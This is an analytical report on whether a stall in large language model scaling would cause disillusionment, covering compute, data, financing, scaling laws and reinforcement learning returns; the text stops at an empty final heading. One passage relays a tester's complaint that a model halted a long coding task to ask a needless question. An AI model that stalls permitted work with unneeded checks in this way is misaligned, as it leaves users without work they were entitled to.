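# Whether a stall in scaling large language models would bring disillusionment, and how a plateau could be detected

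## What scaling, a stall and a disillusionment phase are

Large language models are programs that produce text and code by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since about 2020, developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means increasing the computing power, data and model size used to train and run them, and costs have grown just as fast. Researchers and investors disagree about how long the gains can last and what would happen to the industry if they stopped. Much of the disagreement is hard to follow because people use the word "wall" for several different events.

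### Training and computing power

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that combines them with a piece of text to give a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. During training, the developer feeds in text, compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the predictions become good and the model acquires a great deal of grammar and factual knowledge.

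Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token of training text, so a model with 67 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²³ operations. A scaling law is the empirical finding that a model's prediction error falls smoothly and predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters. Each further cut of the same proportion requires multiplying these inputs again. The finding doesn't establish which tasks a model can do at a given level of error.

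Better methods help too. If a laboratory uses four times the compute of its last training run, and its new methods need only half the compute for the same result, the new run is equivalent to using eight times the compute with the old methods. This product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency is usually called effective compute.

Developers can add compute in three places. One is pre-training, the prediction exercise just described. Microsoft AI (2026), describing how it built the model MAI-Thinking-1, says this stage and a shorter follow-up gave the model "broad predictive competence and knowledge" but did not settle how it should behave or handle long tasks.

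The developer then trains the model with reinforcement learning, setting it problems, often in mathematics or programming, where software can check the answer. The model produces many attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely. A model that has learned in this way to work through intermediate steps before it answers is called a reasoning model. OpenAI released its first in September 2024. The gains were large. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% at the start of 2025 to about 25% that October, largely without bigger training runs.

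Developers can also add computation when the model is in use, by letting it write more intermediate steps on each question or by having it make several attempts and picking one. OpenAI found that its first reasoning model, o1, improved with both more training and more time per question. In AlphaGo Zero, an older program for the board game Go, doubling the search time per move increased playing strength about as much as doubling the program's size and training. Unlike training, which is a one-time expense, longer answers cost extra every time somebody asks a question.

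All three draw on the same stock of chips, so more of one can mean less of another. The best-known case is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that it took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, put as much reinforcement learning as it could into a smaller model because doing the same with a larger one would have taken more experiments, data and time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that companies didn't have enough chips to enlarge pre-training while also serving users and running experiments, or enough of them in one location. Anyone who looked only at the size of training runs would have concluded in 2025 that scaling had stopped.

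### Two measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one number. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The scale has no maximum, and only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

The evaluation group METR publishes time horizons for AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the time horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, though the margin of error for the latter runs from 5 to 66 hours.

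GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 on the ECI, while GPT-5 scores 150 with less training compute. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference, because a separate Epoch AI analysis places the acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out.

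### Four meanings of "wall"

People who say AI has hit a wall may mean that its inputs have stopped growing. Chips, electricity, usable text or money run short, so developers cannot make the next model much bigger than the last. This would show up in budgets and at construction sites before it showed up in test scores. Spending, at least, was still growing in November 2026, when Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing by a factor of four a year and OpenAI's by a factor of three.

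The claim may also mean that inputs keep growing and buy less. Some care is needed here, because diminishing returns are already part of a scaling law. That the next improvement costs more than the last is what the law predicts. The bad news would be results that fall short of the predicted curve, and outsiders can seldom check, since laboratories rarely publish the necessary figures. OpenAI made an exception in November 2026. As thezvi, in *AI #196*, a weekly newsletter, recounts, the company showed how the perplexity of its models after pre-training had improved over time, and called on other laboratories to do the same. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.)

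Progress can also appear to stall because a benchmark is saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates good models from better ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini*, a page on a small model from August 2025, gives a sense of how quickly this happens. The model scored 4% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 and 12% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. The best scores of any model are now 96% and 100%. A chart of the best scores on either test will therefore flatten, even if models keep improving.

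Finally, users may stop noticing gains. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, scored higher than its predecessor on most published tests, but the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) described the early reaction as mixed. He relayed one tester's complaint that the model stopped two hours into building a computer game level to ask which of two internal video files a reviewer should write to. thezvi, in *AI #197*, judged it more intelligent than before but in many ways less useful, and mostly kept using an older model from Anthropic. Users may also miss gains on tasks they don't give a model. Someone who uses one to draft letters, for example, may not find out that it has become better at mathematics.

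Evidence for one of these is usually poor evidence for the others. A saturated benchmark doesn't show whether chips are scarce, and a product launch can disappoint because of bad design choices even when the model is capable.

### Stalls, plateaus and winters

In this report, the frontier is the best measured capability of any model at a given date. A stall is a real stop, or near stop, in gains at the frontier. In a slowdown, gains continue at a clearly lower rate, as would happen if the ECI record went from rising 14 points a year back to rising 6. Both terms refer to what models can do, whether or not anyone has measured it properly.

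A plateau, by contrast, is a flat stretch in a measured series, and it may or may not reflect a stall. Epoch's record contains one. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus reached 126.5 in February 2024. By June 2026 the record had climbed another 36 points. If the index had existed at the end of 2023, readers would have seen a genuine plateau, but they would have been badly wrong to expect it to last. A plateau is false if capability keeps rising during the flat stretch and only the measurement or the timing of releases hides the rise.

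Lower prices are separate from gains in ability. Alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Sol matches September's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on an independent index of test results, at $1.01 a task rather than $6.24. Customers may care more about this sixfold saving than about any record, but it does not advance the frontier, and the industry could keep cutting costs for some time after a stall had begun.

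A disillusionment phase is a lasting fall in expectations that shows in funding, share prices, purchases or hiring. Complaints on social media don't count because they take so little effort, and one bad month on the stock market is too short to count. AI shares fell steeply in October and November 2026, although nobody had shown a stall in capability. That fall will count as the start of a disillusionment phase only if it lasts.

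An AI winter is longer and harsher than a disillusionment phase, with funding for AI research and interest in it shrinking sharply for years. The usual count is two, from about 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000. The term dates from a 1984 conference panel, whose speakers feared that pessimism among researchers would spread to the press and then to funders, and end serious research. A year of falling share prices and cancelled software contracts would be a disillusionment phase, but not a winter if research funding continued.

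The word "disillusionment" is common in this debate largely because of the hype cycle, a diagram from the consulting firm Gartner. It shows expectations of a new technology rising sharply to a peak, dropping into a "trough of disillusionment", and then recovering slowly to a level stretch called the "plateau of productivity", which is unrelated to plateaus in test scores. The hype cycle is not an established law, so AI's peak of enthusiasm does not show that a trough must follow.

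### The frontier in December 2026

On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led its capabilities index, the ECI. Epoch's page on GPT-5 mini lists 173 as the highest ECI score of any model but doesn't name the model. The record in June 2026 was 162.5, held by Claude Fable 5. If one of the two leaders scored 173, the frontier has risen by about ten points in roughly half a year, faster than the earlier rate of 14 points a year. This comparison is rough because Epoch changed its statistical method on 4 November, and the June score alone had a margin of about three points either way.

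The other widely cited scorecard is the Intelligence Index, published by the firm Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.2 took the lead with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Mynavi News reports scores of 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, which scored slightly higher than Carbon at about 17% less cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The order depends on the test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at a twentieth of the cost. That comparison excludes nine tasks on which a substitute model was used in place of Fable.

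How much of this carries over to ordinary work is less clear. Epoch gave six models, including the two leaders, real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents (models that act on a computer over many steps) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That rate doubled in seven months, but it is still far below what a casual reader would expect from a 12-hour time horizon. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes the gap as proof that the benchmarks mislead. He has a point about the level of performance, but the rise from 23% to 46% is hard to reconcile with a stall.

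Laboratories also have more capable models than the ones they have released. METR has investigated how much Anthropic's own systems speed up Anthropic's research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi summarises METR's finding that capabilities have been advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence comes from unreleased models. Anthropic redacted some of the findings, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would bear most directly on a future stall.

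### From inputs to money

A stall would affect the wider world through several steps. Developers use computing power, data and money to produce capability, and the amount they get from the same inputs can change. Testers measure that capability with some error and delay. Researchers, customers and investors form their beliefs from the test scores, from their own use of the products and, to a considerable extent, from one another. Those beliefs then affect share prices, orders and hiring.

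Problems can start at any point in the chain. Investors may lose confidence while the models are still improving, or stay confident for some time after improvement has ended. The money at the end of the chain also pays for the inputs at the beginning. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. If investors and customers became unwilling to fund spending on that scale, computing power would grow more slowly and progress would probably slow too, even if no technical limit were near.

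## What could stop the growth of computing power, data and money

Training compute for the largest models has been growing about fourfold a year. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, an August 2024 study by Epoch AI, compares this with some of the fastest expansions in the history of technology. Mobile phone adoption doubled every year at its peak in the 1980s, and solar installation grew by half every year in the 2000s. Fourfold growth can't go on indefinitely, and the study examines what would end it first.

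It took four possible limits one at a time and estimated the largest training run that each would allow in 2030. Electric power gave the lowest ceiling, about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. Chip manufacturing allowed about 9 × 10²⁹ and training data about 2 × 10³⁰. Latency came last, at about 3 × 10³¹. (The steps of a training run have to happen one after another, and each takes some minimum time however many chips the developer adds.)

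The lowest ceiling sets the limit, and on that basis *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations will likely be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and roughly what fourfold annual growth from GPT-4's release in 2023 would produce. These are middle estimates from wide ranges, and they cover whether such a run is technically possible, not whether anybody would pay for it.

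### Chips and memory

An AI chip is a processor with stacks of fast memory mounted beside it. Few companies can make the memory or join it to the processor, so supply can't jump just because buyers have more money. Epoch AI estimates from chip sales that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, measured in 8-bit operations, a low-precision arithmetic common in AI. It estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold. The second measure also includes memory and the links between chips, which often determine how fast a model can generate text and have apparently improved more than raw arithmetic in newer hardware.

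The leading laboratories have been growing faster than 2.6-fold a year, with Anthropic's spending on compute rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other uses, so the laboratories can outgrow the total for a while by outbidding other buyers. If they held 40% of the total and increased their own compute 3.5-fold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, they would hold all of it in about three years. From then on, they could grow no faster than chip production.

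Chip production could speed up, but capital expenditure on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks a large acceleration would require "dramatic economic changes". On these numbers, chips would cause a slowdown around 2029 or 2030, though growth would still be very fast at 2.6-fold a year.

The supply of AI chips has kept rising, and reports of a shortage reflect demand that exceeds it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even capital expenditure of nearly $700 billion a year wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, partly because some of the money pays for leases and power contracts that provide capacity later. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before. OpenAI's entire stock was equivalent to about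 1.7 million H100s when it disclosed its power capacity.

### Electricity and sites

If scaling continues, the largest training runs will need gigawatts of power by 2030, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* says this much power would be hard to supply, but points to sources that companies can build quickly, such as solar panels with batteries, or gas turbines that bypass the public grid. These cost more than grid power, but a data centre's chips cost far more than its electricity, so companies have good reason to pay the premium rather than leave chips idle.

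Total power supply doesn't look like the problem in the next year or two. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* puts the capacity expected to come online by 2027 at 38 gigawatts, many times what one training run would use. Getting several gigawatts to a single site is harder, though a developer can divide a run among sites. The range in the 2024 study, from 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ operations, was so wide because it depended on how much power developers could gather this way. At the bottom of that range, power would limit the largest runs to a tenth of the central estimate.

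### Training text

Text is the only input whose total stock barely grows. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that public human-written text amounts to about 300 trillion usable tokens, after adjusting for quality and for some benefit from training on the same text several times. It projected that training sets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032.

A rough calculation gives a similar date. To get the lowest prediction error from a given amount of compute, a developer should enlarge the model and its training text at about the same rate. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so a fourfold increase in compute calls for about twice the text. Meta trained its largest Llama model of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens. If that amount doubled every year, it would reach 300 trillion after 4.3 years, in late 2028.

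In the first version of the paper, from 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. They later changed their estimate because well-filtered web pages had proved as useful as books and encyclopaedias, and because developers had learned to reuse text. What counts as usable text depends on technique, so the date can slip again.

Epoch AI says that there is enough public text to continue scaling until at least 2027, and that synthetic data, which models write themselves, can make up much of any shortfall. It thinks the case for synthetic data has grown stronger since reasoning models appeared, because their successful attempts at practice problems can serve as training data. Epoch does not rule out a data bottleneck but thinks it can be overcome.

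The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* is less optimistic. It expects natural text to run out around the end of the decade and cites signs that current reasoning training mostly brings out abilities the model already acquired in pre-training. If that is right, synthetic problems can't replace text for long, because pre-training has to supply those abilities first. If reasoning training instead creates general new abilities, the end of natural text matters much less. The outlook for data seems to depend mainly on which is true, and nobody outside the laboratories can settle that at present. A commenter in the discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* thinks the supply of text is plausibly already a problem at 2026 levels of compute, and likely a serious one at 2028 to 2030 levels.

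### Money

Of the three, money is the hardest to keep growing at current rates. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At fourfold annual growth, that spending would reach $160 billion after one year, $640 billion after two, and more than $1 trillion after about two years and four months, at the end of 2028. At OpenAI's threefold rate, $40 billion would become $1.08 trillion after three years. OpenAI starts a little higher. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

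Cheaper chips would only slow the rise in spending. If the cost of an operation falls by 30% a year, a company that quadruples its compute each year must still increase its spending 2.8-fold. Its spending then passes $1 trillion after a little over three years instead of two years and four months. A trillion dollars is about what the whole industry now invests in a year, and roughly 3% of US economic output. One company might conceivably spend that much, but it is very hard to imagine it quadrupling the sum again a year later.

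Investors seem willing to fund growth in the short run. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looked at Anthropic's construction plans and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, even though the largest laboratories are planning projects that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their profits. This conclusion applies only to the near term, and the study was published in August, before the fall in AI shares. The investors it describes also expected revenue to keep growing.

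Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains why growth in funding might slow gradually. A laboratory can rent existing chips quickly, but a new gigawatt site takes years to build, and a new chip factory takes even longer. As projects grow, investors have to commit more money further ahead, before they know how well the previous generation of models will sell. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A thousand times as much compute would probably cost at least $10 trillion, and an investor who had overestimated the returns would suffer an enormous loss. Sensible investors will therefore increase their spending in steps and check the results between them. Epoch AI expects this to slow both the growth of compute and AI progress.

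If budgets stay level and the cost of an operation falls by 30% a year, compute still grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, with annual growth falling from a factor of 4 to about 1.4 to 1.6. At that rate, a rise in compute like that of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years. A market crash could bring the slowdown forward, though the commenter in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* guesses that models in 2031 would still have at least a third of the compute they would otherwise have.

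### Limits by choice

Voters and the laboratories can also slow this growth. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that they favoured new limits or requirements in 40. Other trackers define the measures differently, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a count of 44 restrictive measures, 21 of them in Ohio. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters rejected data centre development, although the industry and its allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to a group that opposes data centres.

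Many of the measures are narrower than they sound. According to National Law Review, several apply only for a limited time, such as 180 days, or only above a threshold, typically 25 megawatts of electrical demand. State law often protects projects that already have permits. Other measures are severe. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes a ten-year ban in Kansas on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

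Local bans on data centers have had little effect on computing power so far. Local governments and voters across the country have enacted more than 300 bans, and by Tom's Hardware's count these have delayed three developments with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts expected by 2027. A developer that loses a vote in one town can usually try another.

Later projects are more at risk. A 25-megawatt cap doesn't affect a small data centre, but a company would need 40 sites of that size to match a one-gigawatt campus. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their largest ones face delays. A statewide ban would be much harder to avoid than a local one. FOX 2 Detroit notes that the governor-elect of Texas has called for an immediate moratorium, which would probably matter more than all 40 local votes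 together. For now, the votes mostly lengthen the lead times that already worry investors.

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training in 2026 over safety concerns. A short pause has little effect on the growth of inputs. If a laboratory's compute grows fourfold a year and it stops all training for a month, its compute ends up about 11% below where it would have been. That overstates the loss, because new chips keep arriving during the pause and the laboratory restarts with more than it had before. By mid-November both companies had new models at the top of the ECI. A year-long pause would slow growth more, as would one that governments imposed on every laboratory at once, because no competitor could then advance the frontier.

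### The AI100 report and the case for 2030

The best-known recent statement that scaling already faces limits comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. Its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's 12 takeaways. The first is that scaling produced the main advances of the past five years but is "running into data and compute constraints", which shifts the frontier toward reasoning and more computation when models are used.

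*Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports the study panel's view that new high-quality data is running short and compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel thinks further progress will come from better algorithms and from smaller models that spend longer on each problem. It also notes that AI's economic benefits don't yet show up in macroeconomic data or company returns, and concludes that "AI is not yet paying its way".

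The panel and Epoch both think that good human-written text is getting scarce, and they differ mainly on how well synthetic data can replace it. The claim about cost is harder to assess because it depends on who is buying. Frontier compute has been too expensive for universities for years, but Anthropic and OpenAI are still multiplying what they spend on it. A shift toward reasoning models does little to relieve a shortage of compute, since they train and run on the same chips.

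Constantin's headline also goes further than the takeaways do. The final takeaway is that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise us as much as the past five did, which suggests the panel didn't think progress was about to stop.

Epoch's view seems better supported up to about 2028, because it rests on estimates of chips, power and text that other people can check, and growth has continued since Epoch made them. After that, the panel's remark about AI not earning back its costs matters more. Epoch's 2024 study estimated what the industry could build by 2030, but the spending figures suggest that a lack of willing investors will limit growth before a lack of electricity does.

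### What slower compute growth would do to progress

To illustrate how much a slowdown in compute would matter, suppose the ECI rises 15 points a year, close to its recent rate, while training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year (5 × 3), which is 1.176 factors of ten (log₁₀ 15). Each tenfold increase in effective compute therefore corresponds to about 12.8 ECI points (15 ÷ 1.176).

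Now let compute growth fall to 1.5-fold, about what the money arithmetic suggests for the 2030s, and leave efficiency alone. Effective compute grows 1.5 × 3 = 4.5-fold, or 0.65 factors of ten, and the index gains 8.3 points a year. By the definitions used here that is a slowdown and nowhere near a stall. (It assumes that each factor of ten keeps buying the same number of points, which may not hold.)

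The result depends heavily on the threefold figure for efficiency, which nobody knows well. Laboratories don't publish most of their methods, so researchers have to infer efficiency from how much compute different models needed to reach the same result, and a model may do better for other reasons, such as cleaner data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is close to threefold a year. Their range was five to fourteen months, or about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, used benchmark scores instead and got higher but broadly consistent estimates.

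Algorithmic progress may itself need compute, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and some methods show their value only in large models. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress". If compute grows more slowly, experiments do too, and efficiency may not keep improving at its old rate, as the illustration assumed it would.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker build a model on this idea in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress. Because compute and time horizons both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the time horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of compute. When they apply the model to OpenAI's own compute projections, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than they would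 if the trend simply continued.

The same assumption greatly changes the illustration. Ho and colleagues also found that their capability scores predict time horizons fairly well, and they convert the trend up to 2025 into a time horizon that doubles about every four months. If a gain of 15 points a year corresponds to that four-month doubling, the cases compare as follows.

| Growth of compute | Growth of algorithmic efficiency | ECI points per year | Time horizon doubles every |
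|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3x | 15 | 4 months |
| 1.5x | still 5.3x (high estimate) | 9.5 | 6 months |
| 1.5x | still 3x | 8.3 | 7 months |
| 1.5x | still 1.8x (low estimate) | 6.8 | 9 months |
| 1.5x | slows in proportion, to 1.3x | 3.8 | 16 months |

In the "still" rows, efficiency grows at the stated rate both before and after the slowdown. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours, and reaching a working month of about 167 hours would take 3.8 doublings. At the present pace, that would take 15 months. It would take a little over two years if compute slowed but efficiency kept growing threefold, and five years if both slowed.

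The last row is probably too pessimistic. Compute and time horizons grew together so steadily that the historical record can't show what happens when only one of them slows, and Whitfill and colleagues describe their experimental evidence as limited. Their model also rules out AI systems speeding up research without more compute, which METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests may already be happening to some degree. But the third row, which assumes efficiency keeps improving exactly as before, is probably too optimistic, since laboratories already have to choose between running experiments and training larger models. If compute grows by half each year, 4 to 8 points a year seems a reasonable guess.

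## What could make more computing power buy less capability

The estimate of 4 to 8 ECI points a year assumes a fixed return on effective compute. In practice, the return differs greatly depending on whether developers use the compute for pre-training, reinforcement learning or longer running time.

### The scaling law for pre-training

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. They recorded each model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting the next token, and fitted this formula to the results:

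L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure whether a sentence starting "We met on" continues with Monday or Tuesday. A/N^a is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra error from training on a limited amount of text. A and B scale these two errors, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues put E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28.

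More compute can reduce only the part of the loss above E, called the reducible loss. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so developers must divide any extra compute between a larger model (N) and more text (D). With the best division, both error terms shrink at the same rate, and the reducible loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −ab/(a + b). For exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, that power is −0.154. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible loss by about 30% (10^−0.154 ≈ 0.70), and halving that loss takes about 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.154)).

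These numbers turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart, working out each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and found that the formula fitted them badly. The original team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse still. The corrected formula is:

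L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

Under the corrected formula, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 34%, and halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute instead of 90. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text to test their results.

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss | Total loss |
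|---|---|---|
| 1x | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 10x | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 100x | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 1,000x | 0.046 | 1.863 |

The mistake could make normal scaling look like a stall. For a model with 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute, the 2022 formula predicts a loss of about 1.77, well below the 1.86 in the table. Anyone using that formula would have thought scaling had failed, even if the model followed the corrected law exactly. The form of the equation is also still open to revision. In *Skaling* (2026), a modified formula cuts the error in predicting larger models by about two-thirds on one set of training runs, but it is hardly more accurate for the most distant predictions, which matter most here.

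### Why a power law has no plateau

Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the remaining reducible loss, so the gains get smaller but never stop. If compute grows fourfold a year, the corrected formula gives a 22% annual fall in reducible loss. Pre-training would therefore stall only if compute growth slowed, the scaling law stopped holding, or lower loss stopped making models more useful. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, reducible loss would fall by 6% a year.

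A shortage of text would break the scaling law in a predictable way. Suppose training sets stop growing at 300 trillion tokens, the estimated stock of public human-written text. The last term of the formula would then stay at about 0.011. A model sized to make the best use of computing power would need about 4 × 10²⁸ operations to train on that much text, and its reducible loss would be about 0.022. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same text could remove only half of that loss. Epoch AI thought runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030, so on this arithmetic the industry would reach the text limit first, unless synthetic data filled the gap. The calculation extrapolates a long way, since the largest model used to fit the formula had about 16 billion parameters and this one would have more than 20 trillion.

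The link between loss and ability is harder to determine, because no theory connects a loss of 1.86 with the ability to fix a particular bug. The best available evidence is a statistical comparison of many models' ECI scores with their training compute, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Scores rose by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute (about 6.5 points per factor of e), and the paper describes the relationship as close to a straight line across many orders of magnitude.

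Each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the loss by about a third less than the one before, yet adds the same number of ECI points. A given reduction in loss must therefore add more points late in training than early on, perhaps because a good model's remaining errors are disproportionately on hard material, such as the next line of a proof. The straight line may also partly result from how Epoch constructs the index. Either way, it is an observed regularity, and it could end while the loss was still falling as predicted.

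### Returns to reinforcement learning

Outsiders have no formula for reinforcement learning as good as Hoffmann's is for pretraining. Laboratories rarely publish their results, and many 2025 papers tested small changes at very small scales, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), instead estimated slopes from the charts that OpenAI had released with its reasoning models.

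The charts for o1 plot its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, against compute on a logarithmic scale. Using 100 times more compute to run the model raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%, about half the slope. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 fits this fairly well, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

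Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pre-training. The steps from GPT-1 to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Earlier research suggested that matching a 100-fold increase in training takes about 1,000 times more running time. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as running time does, a step of that size would take 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord argues that this is because a model learns something from every token in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning it may produce thousands of tokens before its answer is marked right or wrong. He estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training.

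Despite these poor returns, laboratories could at first scale up reinforcement learning cheaply because they started with so little of it. If it took 1% as much compute as pre-training for o1 and 10% for o3, a tenfold increase added only about 9% to total training compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, as a chart from xAI suggests it did for Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord estimated that developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning a millionfold while at most doubling their training costs, but another millionfold increase would multiply those costs by a million. He thought there might be room for one more tenfold increase before "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

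Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution, because there are few data points and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 charts. Returns also depend on the training method. In one study at much smaller scales, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one.

Ord's charts plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so a change in slope greatly changes how much compute an improvement requires. If better methods doubled the slope, raising a score from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much reinforcement learning instead of 10,000 times, and an improvement the size of one GPT generation would take 1,000 times as much instead of a million. Ord is probably right that reinforcement learning yields less per operation than pre-training, but his numbers could easily be wrong by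 several factors of ten.

In May 2025, Epoch AI expected the growth of reasoning training to slow to the overall compute trend by 2026. Like Ord, it reasoned that a type of training that takes up 1% of the compute budget can grow tenfold in a few months, but once it takes up most of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. The Grok 4 chart suggests that xAI reached this point early, and Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. Outsiders can't confirm the timing, because little public information exists on the training compute of any model since 2024.

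If the growth of reasoning training did slow on schedule, capability growth didn't slow with it. The best ECI score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 173 by late 2026, roughly 18 points a year, compared with the 14 a year that Epoch had measured since the first reasoning models. Better training methods, larger base models and longer running times may all have contributed, but nobody can separate their effects using the public figures.

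### Returns to longer running time

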